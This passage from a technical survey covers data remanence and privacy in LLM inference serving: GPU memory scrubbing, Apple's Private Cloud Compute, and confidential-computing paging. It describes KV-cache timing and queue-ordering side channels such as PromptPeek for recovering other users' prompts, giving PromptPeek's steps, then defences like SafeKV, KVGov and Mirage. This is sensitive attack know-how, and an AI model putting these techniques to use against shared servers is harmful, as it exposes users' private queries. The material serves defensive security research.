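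| When the process releases the memory | The serving process or an intruder, who could find data from many earlier queries | Up to weeks, if the process keeps its memory |
| When another program allocates the memory | Anyone who can bypass the allocator, such as privileged host software | Until another program needs that memory |
| When the device resets | Any program or virtual machine that uses the GPU before the reset | Until the operator resets the GPU |

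Clearing memory on allocation is enough against ordinary programs, which can read only the memory the driver gives them. It would have stopped the 2013 attack on freed GPU memory, and Di Pietro and colleagues proposed building it into NVIDIA's software. But the old data stays in place until the memory is reallocated, so an attacker who bypasses the driver can still read it.

Clearing memory on release removes the data sooner. If the driver does the clearing, it can also clean up after a program that crashes. A program that clears its own memory after each query gives users the best protection from one another, but a crash can stop it before it finishes, so a careful system also has the driver clear memory on release. Ascend-CC clears its input region after every query, but its published steps do not include clearing the KV cache.

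None of these policies protects data still in use. *GPUBreach* (2026), one of the Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory, describes an attacker who reads a model's weights while the model is serving queries on the same GPU. Simple statistics for each layer, such as the average weight, were enough to tell which of four model families a model belonged to, even after fine-tuning.

### What each kind of memory needs

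Registers hold the values a GPU core is working on and belong to one program at a time, so the GPU or its driver has to clear them before another program takes over. A program that needs more registers than the chip has "spills" some into the GPU's main memory. On the GeForce, Di Pietro and colleagues used spilling to read main memory that another program still owned. Clearing memory on release would not have prevented this, because the other program had not released it. The driver had to stop placing spilled registers in memory that was in use, and to clear the spill area afterwards.

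Local memory needs clearing at the end of every kernel. The older NVIDIA cards cleared it only when the program ended, so a program that ran many kernels exposed its data between them. A serving process that runs for weeks would expose data this way the whole time. Application programmers can add clearing code, but much GPU code is in libraries they did not write. The compiler may also delete the instructions that write the zeros, because the program never reads those zeros.

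Clearing HBM after every kernel would break inference, because later kernels need the KV cache and activations stored there. The serving program has to decide when a user's data is no longer needed, because the driver cannot tell one user's part of the memory from another's.

Host memory tends to hold several copies of a prompt. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, put a random identifier in each prompt they sent to llama.cpp, searched the process's memory for it, and found complete prompts after inference had ended. llama.cpp copies the prompt as it reads the request, adds the model's chat format and splits the text into tokens. The memory allocator keeps the freed copies inside the process. Wiping these copies removed much of the leftover text, but the researchers could still recover earlier prompts.

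Their attacker was an ordinary program running under the same user account, such as a browser extension. In a confidential VM, hardware encryption hides these copies from the host, but other software in the VM may still reach them. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that some desktop applications built around such models save prompts to disk as readable text, which clearing memory does not remove.

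Staging buffers differ from the other kinds because, in confidential mode, the user data in them is encrypted. Zeroing them adds little protection, since the host could already have copied the contents. Deleting the session keys on both the CPU and the GPU matters more, because nobody can then use those keys to decrypt an old copy of the buffer. Without confidential mode, the buffers contain readable data and need the same clearing as any other host copy.

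### Scrubbing on NVIDIA's confidential GPUs

NVIDIA's driver clears freed GPU memory in a process the company calls scrubbing. A copy engine normally does the work. In confidential mode, the commands pass through memory that the host can alter, so the driver signs them and sends them to a security processor called SEC2. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reconstructs the steps from the driver's code:

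1. The driver divides the freed memory into chunks and writes a command to zero each one.
2. It signs the commands with a key that it uses only for scrubbing.
3. SEC2 checks each signature, zeroes the chunk and signals that it has finished.
4. After the last chunk, the GPU flushes its caches and sends a final signal.

The flush is necessary because a GPU does not write everything to HBM immediately. Without the flush, the zeros could still be in a cache while the old data remained in HBM.

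Signing the commands stops the host from changing them, for example to clear a different region. The signals SEC2 sends back to the driver are unprotected, because SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, and the GPU has no key for messages in that direction. The host can see when scrubbing happens and alter the signals that report its completion. If it forged a signal, the driver might give the memory to another program before SEC2 had cleared it.

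The IBM and Ohio State team did not carry out such an attack, and its effect would probably be limited because the whole GPU is assigned to one confidential VM. The program that received the memory would run in the same VM as the one that released it. The host would gain nothing directly, because the PCIe firewall blocks it from reading protected memory. The danger is greater if the customer runs programs for several of its own users in that VM.

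The driver creates a second scrubbing key for encryption but does not use it. The researchers suspect that NVIDIA may eventually encrypt the commands with it. This would hide what the driver is clearing, but the completion signals would still need a key for the opposite direction.

When the customer gives up the GPU, SEC2 deletes all session keys. The memory wipe at reset is a separate safeguard, and it would have stopped the 2016 attack between virtual machines, as long as it covered all the memory the tenant used.

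### Memory that never leaves the serving process

Driver scrubbing does not help between queries on a server such as vLLM. The server keeps used cache blocks in its own pool, with the old keys and values still in them, instead of returning the memory to the driver, so the driver does not scrub it.

In normal operation, the next user cannot read these blocks, because the server writes a new request's keys and values into a block before using them and ignores any positions the request has not filled. The risk comes from faults, or from an attacker who runs code in the process. Shi and colleagues' experiment with Alice and Bob mixed up two active requests, but with uncleared blocks, the same fault could also expose a conversation that had already ended. That conversation could be hours old on a quiet server, which may not reuse a block for that long.

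The server could prevent this by zeroing a block once no request needs it, but it could not then reuse its contents for a later prompt that begins with the same text. It could instead clear each block just before giving it to a new request. This would keep that request from reading old data, but the data would stay in the pool until then.

Ending the process is the most thorough way to remove leftover copies from host memory, because the operating system takes back all of the process's memory. If the process also has the weights in GPU memory, restarting it means reloading the model, which took 26 seconds for Llama-3-8B on Ascend-CC. A better design handles users' text in a separate process, which can restart often because it holds no weights.

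### What zeroing costs

An H100 can write to its HBM at up to 3.35 TB per second. For Llama-3-8B's 1 GiB cache at 8,192 tokens, this gives:

time to zero 1 GiB = 1.074 GB / 3,350 GB per second = 0.32 ms

| What the GPU clears | Size | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Cache of a 2,000-token prompt | 262 MB | 0.08 ms |
| Cache of 8,192 tokens | 1.07 GB | 0.32 ms |
| All the cache memory on an 80 GB H100 (488,000 tokens) | 64 GB | 19 ms |

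Zeroing the cache takes very little work compared with answering a query. A 500-token answer requires about 500 reads of the entire cache, so zeroing it once at the end increases cache traffic by about 0.2%.

The actual time depends heavily on how the server issues the commands. A cache of 8,192 tokens fills 512 blocks of 16 tokens. If the server stores each of the 32 layers separately, it must clear 16,384 pieces of 64 KiB. One kernel could take a list of all the pieces and clear them after a single launch. Asad and Grunseid measured 15.7 microseconds for a launch on a B200 in confidential mode. At that rate, if the server launched a separate kernel for each piece, the launches alone would take 0.26 seconds, about 800 times as long as writing the zeros.

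Scrubbing through SEC2 adds a signature and a check for every chunk, followed by the cache flush. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* does not report how long these steps take. The added time matters less for a service that releases its memory only at shutdown than it would if the driver scrubbed after every query.

Measurements on older GPUs also show how much clearing time depends on the method. Di Pietro and colleagues found that clearing local memory added 0.27 ms on the Tesla and 1.66 ms on the GeForce regardless of the amount cleared, so most of the time was fixed overhead. The time to clear the GPU's main memory grew in proportion to the amount cleared. Zhou and colleagues needed 350 ms to overwrite the 1 GB of memory on an NVIDIA card, about a thousand times the estimate for an H100. Their card was much slower, and they filled its memory through a general programming interface, which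 may not have used the card's full speed.

A server can hide much of the remaining delay by clearing blocks while they wait in the pool. It must not reuse a block until the clearing has finished, so it needs enough free blocks to keep new requests from waiting. The clearing also competes with other users' queries for memory bandwidth, but it adds so little traffic that they would probably hardly notice.

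### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute service, announced in 2024, runs AI models that are too large for a phone or laptop. At first it ran only on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* promises that no user data remains in any form after the response has gone back to the user. An intruder who takes over a server may therefore see the requests it is processing, but should find nothing from earlier ones.

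Apple supports this promise with several measures. The inference process deletes a request's data when it finishes. The system also periodically replaces the address spaces that handle user data, in case any data has stayed in memory by mistake. For data on disk, the server creates new random encryption keys at every restart and never saves the old ones, so nobody can read files from before the restart. Apple also left out remote login and general-purpose logging, which administrators of ordinary servers could use to copy prompts.

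Apple's promise is less detailed about memory. Apple writes that the process "deletes" the data, but does not say whether it overwrites every copy with zeros. Apple also replaces address spaces periodically, which suggests that it does not rely on deletion alone. A copy that the process missed could remain until the next replacement, and Apple does not give a fixed interval for these.

Outsiders can check part of this. Apple records a fingerprint of every software release in a public log, and nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. A user's device sends a request only to servers whose attestation matches a release in the log. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days, so researchers can look for code that keeps or exports user data.

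Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for inspecting the system's software. Researchers can run a release in a virtual machine on a Mac, send it prompts, and modify or debug it. Apple has also published the source code of some components, including the one that filters outgoing logs. It pays up to $50,000 for a flaw that accidentally discloses data, and up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs the attacker's code with full rights.

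These tools are better suited to checking the software than the hardware. The virtual machine replaces the server's graphics hardware with a simulated version, so a test on a Mac cannot show what stays in a real server's GPU memory. LeftoverLocals, a leak of data left in GPU memory, affected Apple chips. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* argues that users cannot yet fully verify any private AI cloud, because they must still trust the hardware maker and the operators of other parts of the system.

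Trail of Bits, the security company where Sorensen and Khlaaf found LeftoverLocals, pointed out another limit. Its *PCC* (2024) accepts that a service can avoid keeping data if it only runs models, but notes that some data would remain if Apple also trained models on users' requests. Apple's description of the service mentions only inference.

In 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors in confidential mode. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, a dedicated process first reads the incoming data for each request, and the system replaces the inference software that requests share after a short time. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview. It also said it would let researchers test live servers in a research mode, which could let them check what remains in GPU memory.

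## Keeping attention caches across queries and users

Chat applications send the whole conversation with each new message, so a server that cleared the KV cache after every query would have to reprocess the earlier text at every turn. Prompts from different users also share text, because most applications put a fixed set of instructions, the system prompt, before each question. Reusing the cache for prompts that begin the same way, known as prefix caching, saves a lot of computation, but it can let one user find out what another has sent.

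### How the server finds a match

A token's keys and values depend on every token before it and on none after it. Two prompts can therefore share a cache from the first token up to the point where they differ. vLLM identifies each 16-token block of a prompt by a hash. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, writes the hashes as a chain:

h₀ = H(tokens of block 0)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens of block j)

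Each hash includes the previous one, so it identifies both the block's text and everything before it. When a new prompt arrives, the server computes the prompt's hashes in order, looks them up, and stops at the first one it cannot find. SGLang instead uses a tree that branches where prompts diverge, so it can match single tokens rather than whole blocks.

Suppose a bank's assistant has a 2,000-token system prompt, which fills exactly 125 blocks. Alice asks a 48-token question, and Bob later asks a different 32-token question.

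| Text | Blocks | Alice's query | Bob's query |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0–124 | The GPU computes and stores them | The GPU reuses them |
| Alice's question | 125–127 | The GPU computes and stores them | No match |
| Bob's question | 125–126 | – | The GPU computes and stores them |

The GPU processes only 32 of Bob's 2,032 tokens. Sharing also saves memory. With Llama-3-8B, fifty separate copies of the system prompt's cache would need 13 GB. But if the application put each user's name at the start of the prompt, block 0 would differ and no later block would match.

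### What a fast first token reveals

On an NVIDIA A100 running Qwen2.5-7B, Addagada measured a time to first token (TTFT) of 149.6 ms for a new 2,119-token prompt and 32.8 ms when the prompt was already in the server's cache. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the GPU reads the stored values from HBM instead of computing them.

Any customer can measure this delay. If Bob sends a long text for the first time and the answer starts unusually soon, someone else must have sent the same text recently. Bob might know that the bank's application turns a form into "Show transactions for account" followed by a number. He can then fill in a particular number to test whether anyone has just asked about that account.

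Recovering unknown text word by word is harder. In Addagada's measurements, each cached token saved an average of 0.055 ms and each block of 16 saved 0.9 ms. Internet delays easily vary by more than that.

### Three ways to recover prompts

PromptPeek, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, developed, avoids this problem by watching the order of the replies. When requests were waiting, SGLang by default served those with the longest cached match first. Suppose the victim's prompt starts "Imagine you are an IT expert" and the attacker has already recovered the first three words:

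1. A language model on the attacker's computer suggests likely next tokens, such as "a", "an" and "the".
2. The attacker sends enough dummy requests reading "Imagine you are %" to fill the server, so that later requests have to wait.
3. The attacker then sends more dummies, one request for each suggested token, and a last group of dummies.
4. The waiting dummies match four cached tokens, because earlier dummies are in the cache. The correct guess also matches four, thanks to the victim's prompt, while the wrong guesses match three.
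5. The reply to the correct guess arrives before those to the last dummies, and the replies to the wrong guesses arrive after them.

The table compares this attack with two others. The success rates for EarlyBird, an attack by Song and colleagues, come from *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Those for InputSnatch, a 2024 attack by Zheng and colleagues, come from Addagada.

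| Attack | Setting | What the attacker observes | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptPeek | SGLang, Llama-2-13B, one A100 | Order of replies | 95% for whole prompts, 98% for templates, 99% for users' inputs to a known template |
| EarlyBird | Caches that match single tokens | Time to first token | 89%, with about 113 requests per token |
| InputSnatch, prefix cache | Medical prompts with a known template | Response time | 62% for diseases, 13.5% for symptom descriptions |
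| InputSnatch, semantic cache | Legal questions in 13 fields | Response time | 43–100%, depending on the field |

A semantic cache stores finished answers and returns them for questions with a similar meaning, so the attacker doesn't need the exact wording.

PromptPeek's percentages include partial recoveries. Without prior knowledge, it recovered 1,075 of 1,333 prompts completely, but only 56 of the 180 in the least regular dataset. Knowing the template helped the attacker greatly, and 60 guesses were then enough to learn a user's gender, age, weight and height from a fitness prompt. The guess counts exclude dummy requests, and the tests that produced them had only one victim on the server.

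In a separate test, PromptPeek recovered much less text once there were more than 200 other users, because the server ran short of memory and discarded the victim's cache too soon. Each simulated user sent only 40 requests every three hours, so 200 users sent less than one request per second in total. A busy single-GPU server would easily exceed that rate.

Larger blocks also make it harder to recover free text. Recent versions of vLLM no longer allow one-token blocks, and with 16 tokens per block an attacker would have to guess all 16 at once, from about 10⁸³ possibilities. But Addagada points out that larger blocks don't protect a value entered in a form. An eight-digit account number has only 10⁸ possible values, and testing a particular number takes a single request, whatever the block size.

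### Audits of commercial services

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the timing difference in 17 commercial services in September and October 2024, as reported in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. They sent random 5,000-token prompts from one account and prompts with the same beginning from another, then compared 250 response times for the second group with 250 for entirely new prompts. They detected caching at eight companies, and at seven of them customers in different organizations shared a cache. At least five companies made changes after the researchers reported this.

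Gu and colleagues could tell whether someone had sent a given long text, but they did not manage to extract unknown prompts. They couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, and they couldn't simply repeat a measurement, because the first attempt caches the guess. They considered EarlyBird unlikely to threaten real services at the time, because its test had no network delay and an attacker who knew what kinds of prompts to expect and could clear the cache.

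Intermediaries have since brought cache sharing back. OpenRouter, a large intermediary, forwards its customers' requests to many model providers, normally under its own accounts. In tests from late 2025, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) found no sharing between separate accounts at OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks when requests went directly to the providers, but found some at all three when requests went through OpenRouter. Matches from another customer's prompt appeared in all the Groq requests that reported a cached-token count and in 4.8% of the OpenAI requests. The sharing disappeared when each customer used their own provider key.

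*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested for leaks between users mainly by looking at the number of input tokens each reply listed as cached, which customers use to check their discounts. This number revealed a leak at Groq that timing alone would have missed. In the basic test, Alice sends a long random prompt, Bob sends the same one, Alice repeats it, and Bob sends an unrelated one. If the server reports cached tokens only for the second and third requests, Bob has read from Alice's cache.

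This happened for 12 of 28 widely used models on OpenRouter in the summer of 2026. One model passed the test, 11 gave inconclusive results, and four were not tested. On one commercial route, the researchers also recovered eight consecutive words of a secret they had planted, though they chose each word from only four candidates.

A large intermediary may be unable to give every customer a separate provider account. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI separates caches by organization, and Anthropic separates them by workspace, with at most 100 workspaces per organization. Five open-source programs for running an intermediary service let customers share provider accounts by default.

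### How well timing works on a busy server

For *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar tested the timing signal in September 2026 on a vLLM server that real users were also using. The server ran a model with 8 billion weights on one NVIDIA GB10, a chip for small desktop machines. The study measures the signal as the difference between average response times with and without a match, divided by their typical variation. This ratio fell from 0.78 to 0.21 when two programs began sending extra requests. Going from two programs to four or eight made no further detectable difference.

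A larger experiment varied how much of the measurement time overlapped with extra requests. AUROC is the chance that a cached request looks faster than an uncached one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Overlap with extra requests | AUROC | Correct from one pair of measurements | Correct from nine pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.650 | 69.5% | 89.5% |
| 61% | 0.531 | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Nearly 100% | 0.574 | 58.4% | 69.9% |

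The signal was weakest at an intermediate load. Abu Bakar suggests that constant traffic disturbs both measurements in a pair about equally, while intermittent traffic may slow only one of them. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it.

The figures for nine pairs are calculations that assume independent measurements. A real attacker would struggle to get nine, for the reason Gu and colleagues give. However, the calculations only use which request was faster, and an attacker who also used the size of the time difference could do better.

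The signal also weakened under load on a vLLM server with two GPUs, from 3.42 to 0.51. Two tests with SGLang were inconclusive because another service was using the same hardware. A success rate from a quiet laboratory server therefore probably overstates how well a timing attack would work on a busy one. Abu Bakar still warns operators not to treat traffic as a defence, since an attacker can wait for a quiet hour. Traffic also does not hide a reported cached-token count. PromptPeek fills the queue deliberately.

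### Why encrypting memory does not help

These attackers send ordinary requests without reading the server's memory. The serving program can read the cache, and it answers sooner when it finds a match. Encrypting HBM or the PCIe link hides data from the host, but it doesn't change how much work the GPU does. Attestation doesn't help either, because the leak is in the approved program.

Encrypting data with a different key for each user would close the channel only if it stopped the server from reusing one user's cache for another, which would amount to giving each user a separate cache.

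If users share a cache, an operator could use timing to test guesses about their prompts, even when the model runs in a confidential VM. The operator could send a guess as an ordinary customer and then measure how soon the encrypted reply to another user's prompt appears. A fast reply would suggest that the prompt began with the guessed text.

### No reuse, or a separate cache for each user

An operator can close the channel by turning prefix caching off or by zeroing each block when its query ends. On Addagada's A100, the first token for a fully matching prompt would then take 4.6 times as long.

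A separate cache for each user preserves reuse within a conversation. Gu and colleagues recommended this approach and expected it to keep much of the benefit, because they thought different users would rarely send long identical beginnings. Chu and colleagues' figures show that this depends on the application:

| Dataset | Reuse within one user's prompts | Reuse between users |
|---|---|---|
| Multiturn Chat | 31.5% | 9.5% |
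| ShareGPT | 7.1% | 25.5% |
| Prompt Multitasks | 0% | 63.1% |

In their hardware tests, separate caches increased the time to first token by 2.3 to 8.9% for Llama-2-13B and by 8.3 to 38.9% for Llama-2-70B. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) measured an increase of about 45% for a model with 14 billion weights at moderate load.

A common compromise is to share only the system prompt's cache. This works well if all users of an application have the same long instructions, but it misses other text that they could safely share, such as public documents.

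### Selective sharing with SafeKV

Chu and colleagues' system, SafeKV, tries to find that other text automatically. It marks every new cache block as private to the user who created it and then checks the text in the background. If the text looks harmless, SafeKV makes the block available to everyone.

The check has up to three stages. Simple rules first search for patterns such as telephone numbers. This takes about 0.1 ms, but the rules were right in fewer than 40% of test cases. A small language model then examines the text in about 0.12 seconds and is about 97% accurate on ordinary examples. If its result is uncertain, the large model that answers users' questions makes the decision, which happened for fewer than 8% of requests. Slow checks delay sharing but not the user's answer.

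Chu and colleagues tested SafeKV on a server with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs, using long conversations with personal details added. Compared with full sharing, separate caches increased time to first token (TTFT) by 50.41% for Qwen3-235B, while SafeKV increased it by 11.74%. For DeepSeek-R1, separate caches increased it by 118% and SafeKV by 34.28%. TTFT was therefore about 26% shorter with SafeKV than with separate caches for Qwen3-235B, and about 38% shorter for DeepSeek-R1. All the methods performed similarly on short, unrelated questions, which offer little to reuse.

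SafeKV's protection is incomplete. On average, it prevented the attacker from recognizing sensitive cached text in just over 94% of test periods. Yan and Zhang object that a mistake by the detector exposes a sensitive text completely. The detector was also tuned to personal data, so it might not flag a confidential business plan that contains no names or numbers.

As a second safeguard, SafeKV monitors the ratio of different users to cache matches for each block and makes suspicious blocks private again. But Chu and colleagues describe the trigger inconsistently, as an unusually high ratio in one description and a persistently low one in another. An attacker with many accounts would raise the ratio and one with a single account would lower it, so a real system would probably need both rules. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) proposes another form of selective isolation.

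### A secret value in the hash

KVGov, which Addagada proposed in August 2026, separates users by changing the hash. The server computes a value σ for each user from the user's identity and a secret key, and adds it to the first block:

h₀ = H(σ, tokens of block 0)

Every later hash depends on h₀, so the same prompt has different hashes for Alice and Bob, and Bob's guesses can never match Alice's blocks. Computing σ takes about 1.3 microseconds longer than an ordinary hash. vLLM's existing `cache_salt` option works this way. In this form, however, users can't share the cached system prompt either, so the method is no more efficient than separate caches.

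Addagada therefore suggests adding σ only where the private text begins. If that is block k, its hash becomes H(σ, hₖ₋₁, tokens of block k). Earlier blocks remain common to all users and later ones are private. For a prompt with 2,000 shared and 119 private tokens, Addagada's estimate works out as follows:

TTFT = 32.8 + 119 × (149.6 / 2,119) = 41.2 ms

benefit retained = (149.6 − 41.2) / (149.6 − 32.8) = 93%

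Only the times of 149.6 and 32.8 ms were measured on hardware. The estimate is slightly conservative, because the time per token includes some fixed overhead that the 32.8 ms already covers. It also depends heavily on the prompt. If 1,500 of the 2,119 tokens were shared, the server would keep 63% of the benefit. Nobody has measured this version in operation, and current serving programs have no setting for where to add σ. Sun and colleagues modelled 5,713 recorded requests and found a similarly favourable result, with costs rising by 1.7 to 2.5% when customers were separated after the public text.

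KVGov's security figures come from a simulation in which every match takes 5 ms and every miss takes 50 ms. Attack success falls from 100% to 0%, but Addagada acknowledges that both numbers follow directly from these assumptions. The argument for the method is cryptographic, and it is strong as long as the server knows which user sent each request. If an intermediary replaced its customers' identities with its own, they would all get the same σ.

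Addagada also claims that adding σ later leaves no timing signal between users, but this is true only of the private part. Any customer of the server could still test whether a particular system prompt is in use, and Addagada notes elsewhere that such prompts often contain confidential company rules. An operator could solve this by giving each application its own secret value for the system prompt and each user a separate secret value for the rest.

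### Delaying the answer

Mirage, which Yan and Zhang presented in November 2026, lets all users share the cache but hides the time saved. It counts how many different continuations users have tried after a sensitive prompt beginning. Once there are too many, it delays answers so that a match looks like a miss. It delays every token by the same amount, because delaying only the first would make the next few arrive in a burst. The GPU can work on other requests during the delay.

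In tests with real models on SGLang, Mirage reduced the success rate of three published attacks to roughly that of guessing, with up to 1.6 times the throughput of separate caches. But it answers the first few guesses at full speed. That may be acceptable against an attacker who needs hundreds of guesses to reconstruct a prompt, but an attacker checking one account number needs only one guess. The delay also doesn't hide cache hits if the service reports cached tokens or discounts them, so the operator would have to conceal the count and charge the full price.

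## Paging and swapping weights that cannot stay in memory

A system can keep decrypted weights in protected memory only if they fit there and nothing else needs the space. Early enclaves had far less memory than most models need. A phone can hold a small language model, but its other apps need the memory when the model is idle. A server may rotate several models through one GPU, or run a model larger than the GPU's memory. In each case, the system removes weights from protected memory and reloads them later, which takes time each time because it must read and decrypt them again.

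Weights are easier to remove from memory than user data because they never change. The encrypted original is still on disk, so the system can drop the decrypted copy without saving it, as long as it clears the memory before giving it to anyone else. A KV cache has no such original, so the system has to either encrypt and save it or recompute it later.

### Paging in early enclaves

Intel's SGX lets a program use more memory than its enclave has. When the program needs a page outside the enclave, SGX encrypts an older page and moves it to ordinary memory. It then fetches the requested page, decrypts it and checks that nobody has altered it.

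In *Memory-Efficient Deep Learning Inference in Trusted Execution Environments*, Truong, Gallagher and colleagues (2021) measured this effect on VGG-16, an image-recognition model that needs over 1 GB of memory. They tested four enclave sizes on Microsoft's cloud. The table shows the time to process one image, with the ratio to the time outside the enclave in brackets.

| Enclave memory and CPU cores | Outside the enclave | Inside, unmodified | Inside, optimized |
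|---|---|---|---|
| 28 MB, 1 core | 3.17 s | 84.64 s (26.7×) | 3.47 s (1.09×) |
| 56 MB, 2 cores | 1.86 s | 28.60 s (15.4×) | 2.43 s (1.31×) |
| 112 MB, 4 cores | 1.11 s | 11.26 s (10.1×) | 1.87 s (1.68×) |
| 168 MB, 8 cores | 0.81 s | 4.38 s (5.4×) | 1.67 s (2.06×) |

Most of the slowdown in the smallest enclave came from moving the same pages in and out repeatedly. To process an image layer, the program copied the layer's input into a matrix nine times as large, then went through the whole matrix once for every row of the output. If the matrix did not fit in the enclave, each pass evicted pages that the next pass needed. A layer with a 123 MB matrix caused about 1.8 million evictions in each of the three smaller enclaves, but 30,000 in the 168 MB one.

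The researchers solved this problem by partitioning, or processing a few rows of the image at a time so that each piece fits. In the smallest enclave, this cut the time for that layer from 17.9 seconds to 0.40 seconds.

Partitioning did not help with the model's largest block of weights, which takes up 392 MB. The program uses each of these weights only once per image, so SGX must load them all however the program divides the work. Loading them took 1.10 seconds, while the calculation took 0.03 seconds. Truong and colleagues therefore shrank the weights by storing them in 16 bits instead of 32 or by compressing them. The 16-bit version was just as accurate.

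The combined result of 1.09 times the normal duration probably understates the enclave's overhead. The partitioned layer ran faster inside the enclave than the original layer did outside it, where it took 0.55 seconds. Partitioning would probably have sped up the program outside the enclave too, which would make the real overhead larger than 9%.

Language models resemble the 392 MB block because they read every weight once per generated token. SGX loaded that block at about 356 MB per second, and at that speed, paging in Llama-3-8B would take 45 seconds per token. A practical system therefore has to keep all the weights in memory while it generates an answer, and can release them only between answers.

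### Starting a protected model on a phone

TZ-LLM, which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University presented at the EuroSys conference in April 2026, frees weights from memory between answers. It is meant to stop phone owners and malicious apps from copying a company's model. TrustZone divides the phone into a normal world, which runs the usual operating system and apps, and a secure world that the normal world cannot access. Llama-3-8B with 8-bit weights takes up 7.9 GB, and phones have at most 24 GB of memory, so permanently reserving 7.9 GB would leave too little for everything else.

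The simple alternative is to load the model for each request. *TZ-LLM* reports that this adds 11.6 seconds for Llama-3-8B. Starting the software takes 2.3 seconds, obtaining the memory takes up to 4.2 seconds, and decryption takes 0.9 seconds, which leaves about 4.2 seconds for reading the file from flash storage.

Obtaining memory takes so long because TrustZone can protect only eight regions, and each must be physically contiguous, but a phone's free memory is usually scattered. Linux can set aside an area for only data that it can move. When the secure world needs the area, Linux copies this data elsewhere one page at a time.

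TZ-LLM brings in the weights piece by piece, in the order in which the model uses them:

1. The secure world asks Linux for memory directly after the region it already has, and checks that the address it receives really is adjacent.
2. The normal world reads encrypted weights from flash straight into this memory, which is still open.
3. The secure world extends its protected region over the new memory.
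4. It decrypts the weights and verifies them with a checksum.
5. The NPU and CPU use them to process the prompt.
6. After the answer, the secure world clears memory from the end of the region and returns it to Linux.

As in Ascend-CC, the system locks the memory before it decrypts anything. Reading into unprotected memory first also avoids an extra copy, because the normal world cannot write to a protected region.

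The steps for different layers overlap. The table shows a simplified schedule in which every step takes equally long.

| Time slot | Obtain memory | Read | Protect and decrypt | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layer 1 | – | – | – |
| 2 | Layer 2 | Layer 1 | – | – |
| 3 | Layer 3 | Layer 2 | Layer 1 | – |
| 4 | Layer 4 | Layer 3 | Layer 2 | Layer 1 |
| 5 | Layer 5 | Layer 4 | Layer 3 | Layer 2 |

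In practice, the steps take different amounts of time, and several compete for the CPU. TZ-LLM first runs any computation that is ready, and otherwise prepares the earliest missing layer. It also splits the preparation into small pieces so that it can interrupt this work as soon as a computation becomes ready. These interruptions alone shortened TTFT by up to 16.2%.

### Why the first layers should stay

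If the phone has memory to spare, TZ-LLM leaves some weights in the protected region for the next request. The first layers are the best to keep, because without them nothing can be computed in the first three slots of the schedule above. If layers 1 to 3 are already in memory, computation starts at once while the system prepares layer 4. Keeping the last three layers would save just as much reading but leave the initial wait unchanged.

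This choice also suits TrustZone's contiguous regions. The first layers are at the start of the region, so TZ-LLM can release the last layers first and shrink the region from its end without leaving gaps.

The delay falls roughly in proportion to the share of weights kept in memory, until the computation takes longer than preparing the remaining layers. Keeping more layers in memory then saves hardly any time. A long prompt reaches this point with a smaller share of weights in memory because it needs more computation.

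### What TZ-LLM costs

The researchers tested four models, with 1.1 to 8 billion weights, on a development board with 16 GB of memory. They filled much of the memory with other data to make contiguous space hard to find.

| Compared with | TZ-LLM's TTFT |
|---|---|
| A simple TEE version, which loads everything first and computes on the CPU | 76.1–90.9% lower |
| An unprotected version that also loads from flash | 5.2–28.3% higher |
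| An unprotected version with all weights already in memory | Up to 8.5 times as long |

The first comparison is a poor measure of how much overlapping the steps helps, because the simple version does not use the NPU. The NPU alone shortened TTFT by up to 87.2%, and overlapping shortened it by up to a further 40.6%. The second row best shows the overhead of protection on a phone that cannot keep the model loaded.

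The factor of 8.5 is a worst case. For 512-token prompts, TTFT was only 13.0 to 18.9% longer than with all weights in memory, because most of the loading overlapped with computation. Relative to the unprotected version that loads from flash, the added delay was largest for medium-length prompts, at 22.2 to 55.3% for 128 tokens, compared with at most 22.3% for 32 tokens and 15.2% for 512. With short prompts, the system spends most of its time waiting for flash storage, and with long ones it waits for the processors. At medium lengths, the CPU has to obtain memory, decrypt and compute, and it cannot overlap these tasks.

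Once TZ-LLM starts answering, the weights stay in memory and it generates tokens only 1.3 to 4.9% more slowly than an unprotected system. Most of this slowdown comes from sharing the NPU with ordinary apps. The normal world still schedules the NPU, so TZ-LLM puts an empty placeholder in the queue for every secure job. When the placeholder's turn comes, the secure world first blocks the normal world's access to the NPU's controls, then waits for any running job to finish, and then lets the NPU access protected memory. If the secure world allowed that access earlier, a job that a hostile operating system had already started could copy the weights.

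TZ-LLM does not defend against physical attacks, and TrustZone does not encrypt memory, although the phone's owner is one of the people the design is meant to stop. The normal world can also see how much memory each group of weights needs and how long each NPU job takes, which may reveal the model's structure but not its weights. TZ-LLM discards the whole KV cache after each answer, so it must process the earlier conversation again to answer a follow-up question.

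### Contiguous regions or page tables

Page tables can protect scattered memory. The phone's operating system runs under a small hypervisor, which translates the system's addresses into physical ones. The hypervisor locks a page anywhere in memory by removing it from its own page table. It also removes the page from the SMMU's tables to block DMA.

TZ-LLM rejects this method because the extra translation slows down every app for as long as the protection is on. In tests, it slowed Geekbench, a set of typical programs, by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at most. Moving data to make contiguous space slowed the same programs by up to 6.7%, but only while the model was processing a prompt.

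Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), who work at the same institute, chose page tables instead in *FlexServe*. With 8 GB of other data in memory, obtaining 8 GB of contiguous memory took 6.44 seconds, while obtaining and locking the same amount page by page took 0.57 seconds. Returning the memory took 0.50 seconds for the contiguous block and 0.16 seconds for the pages.

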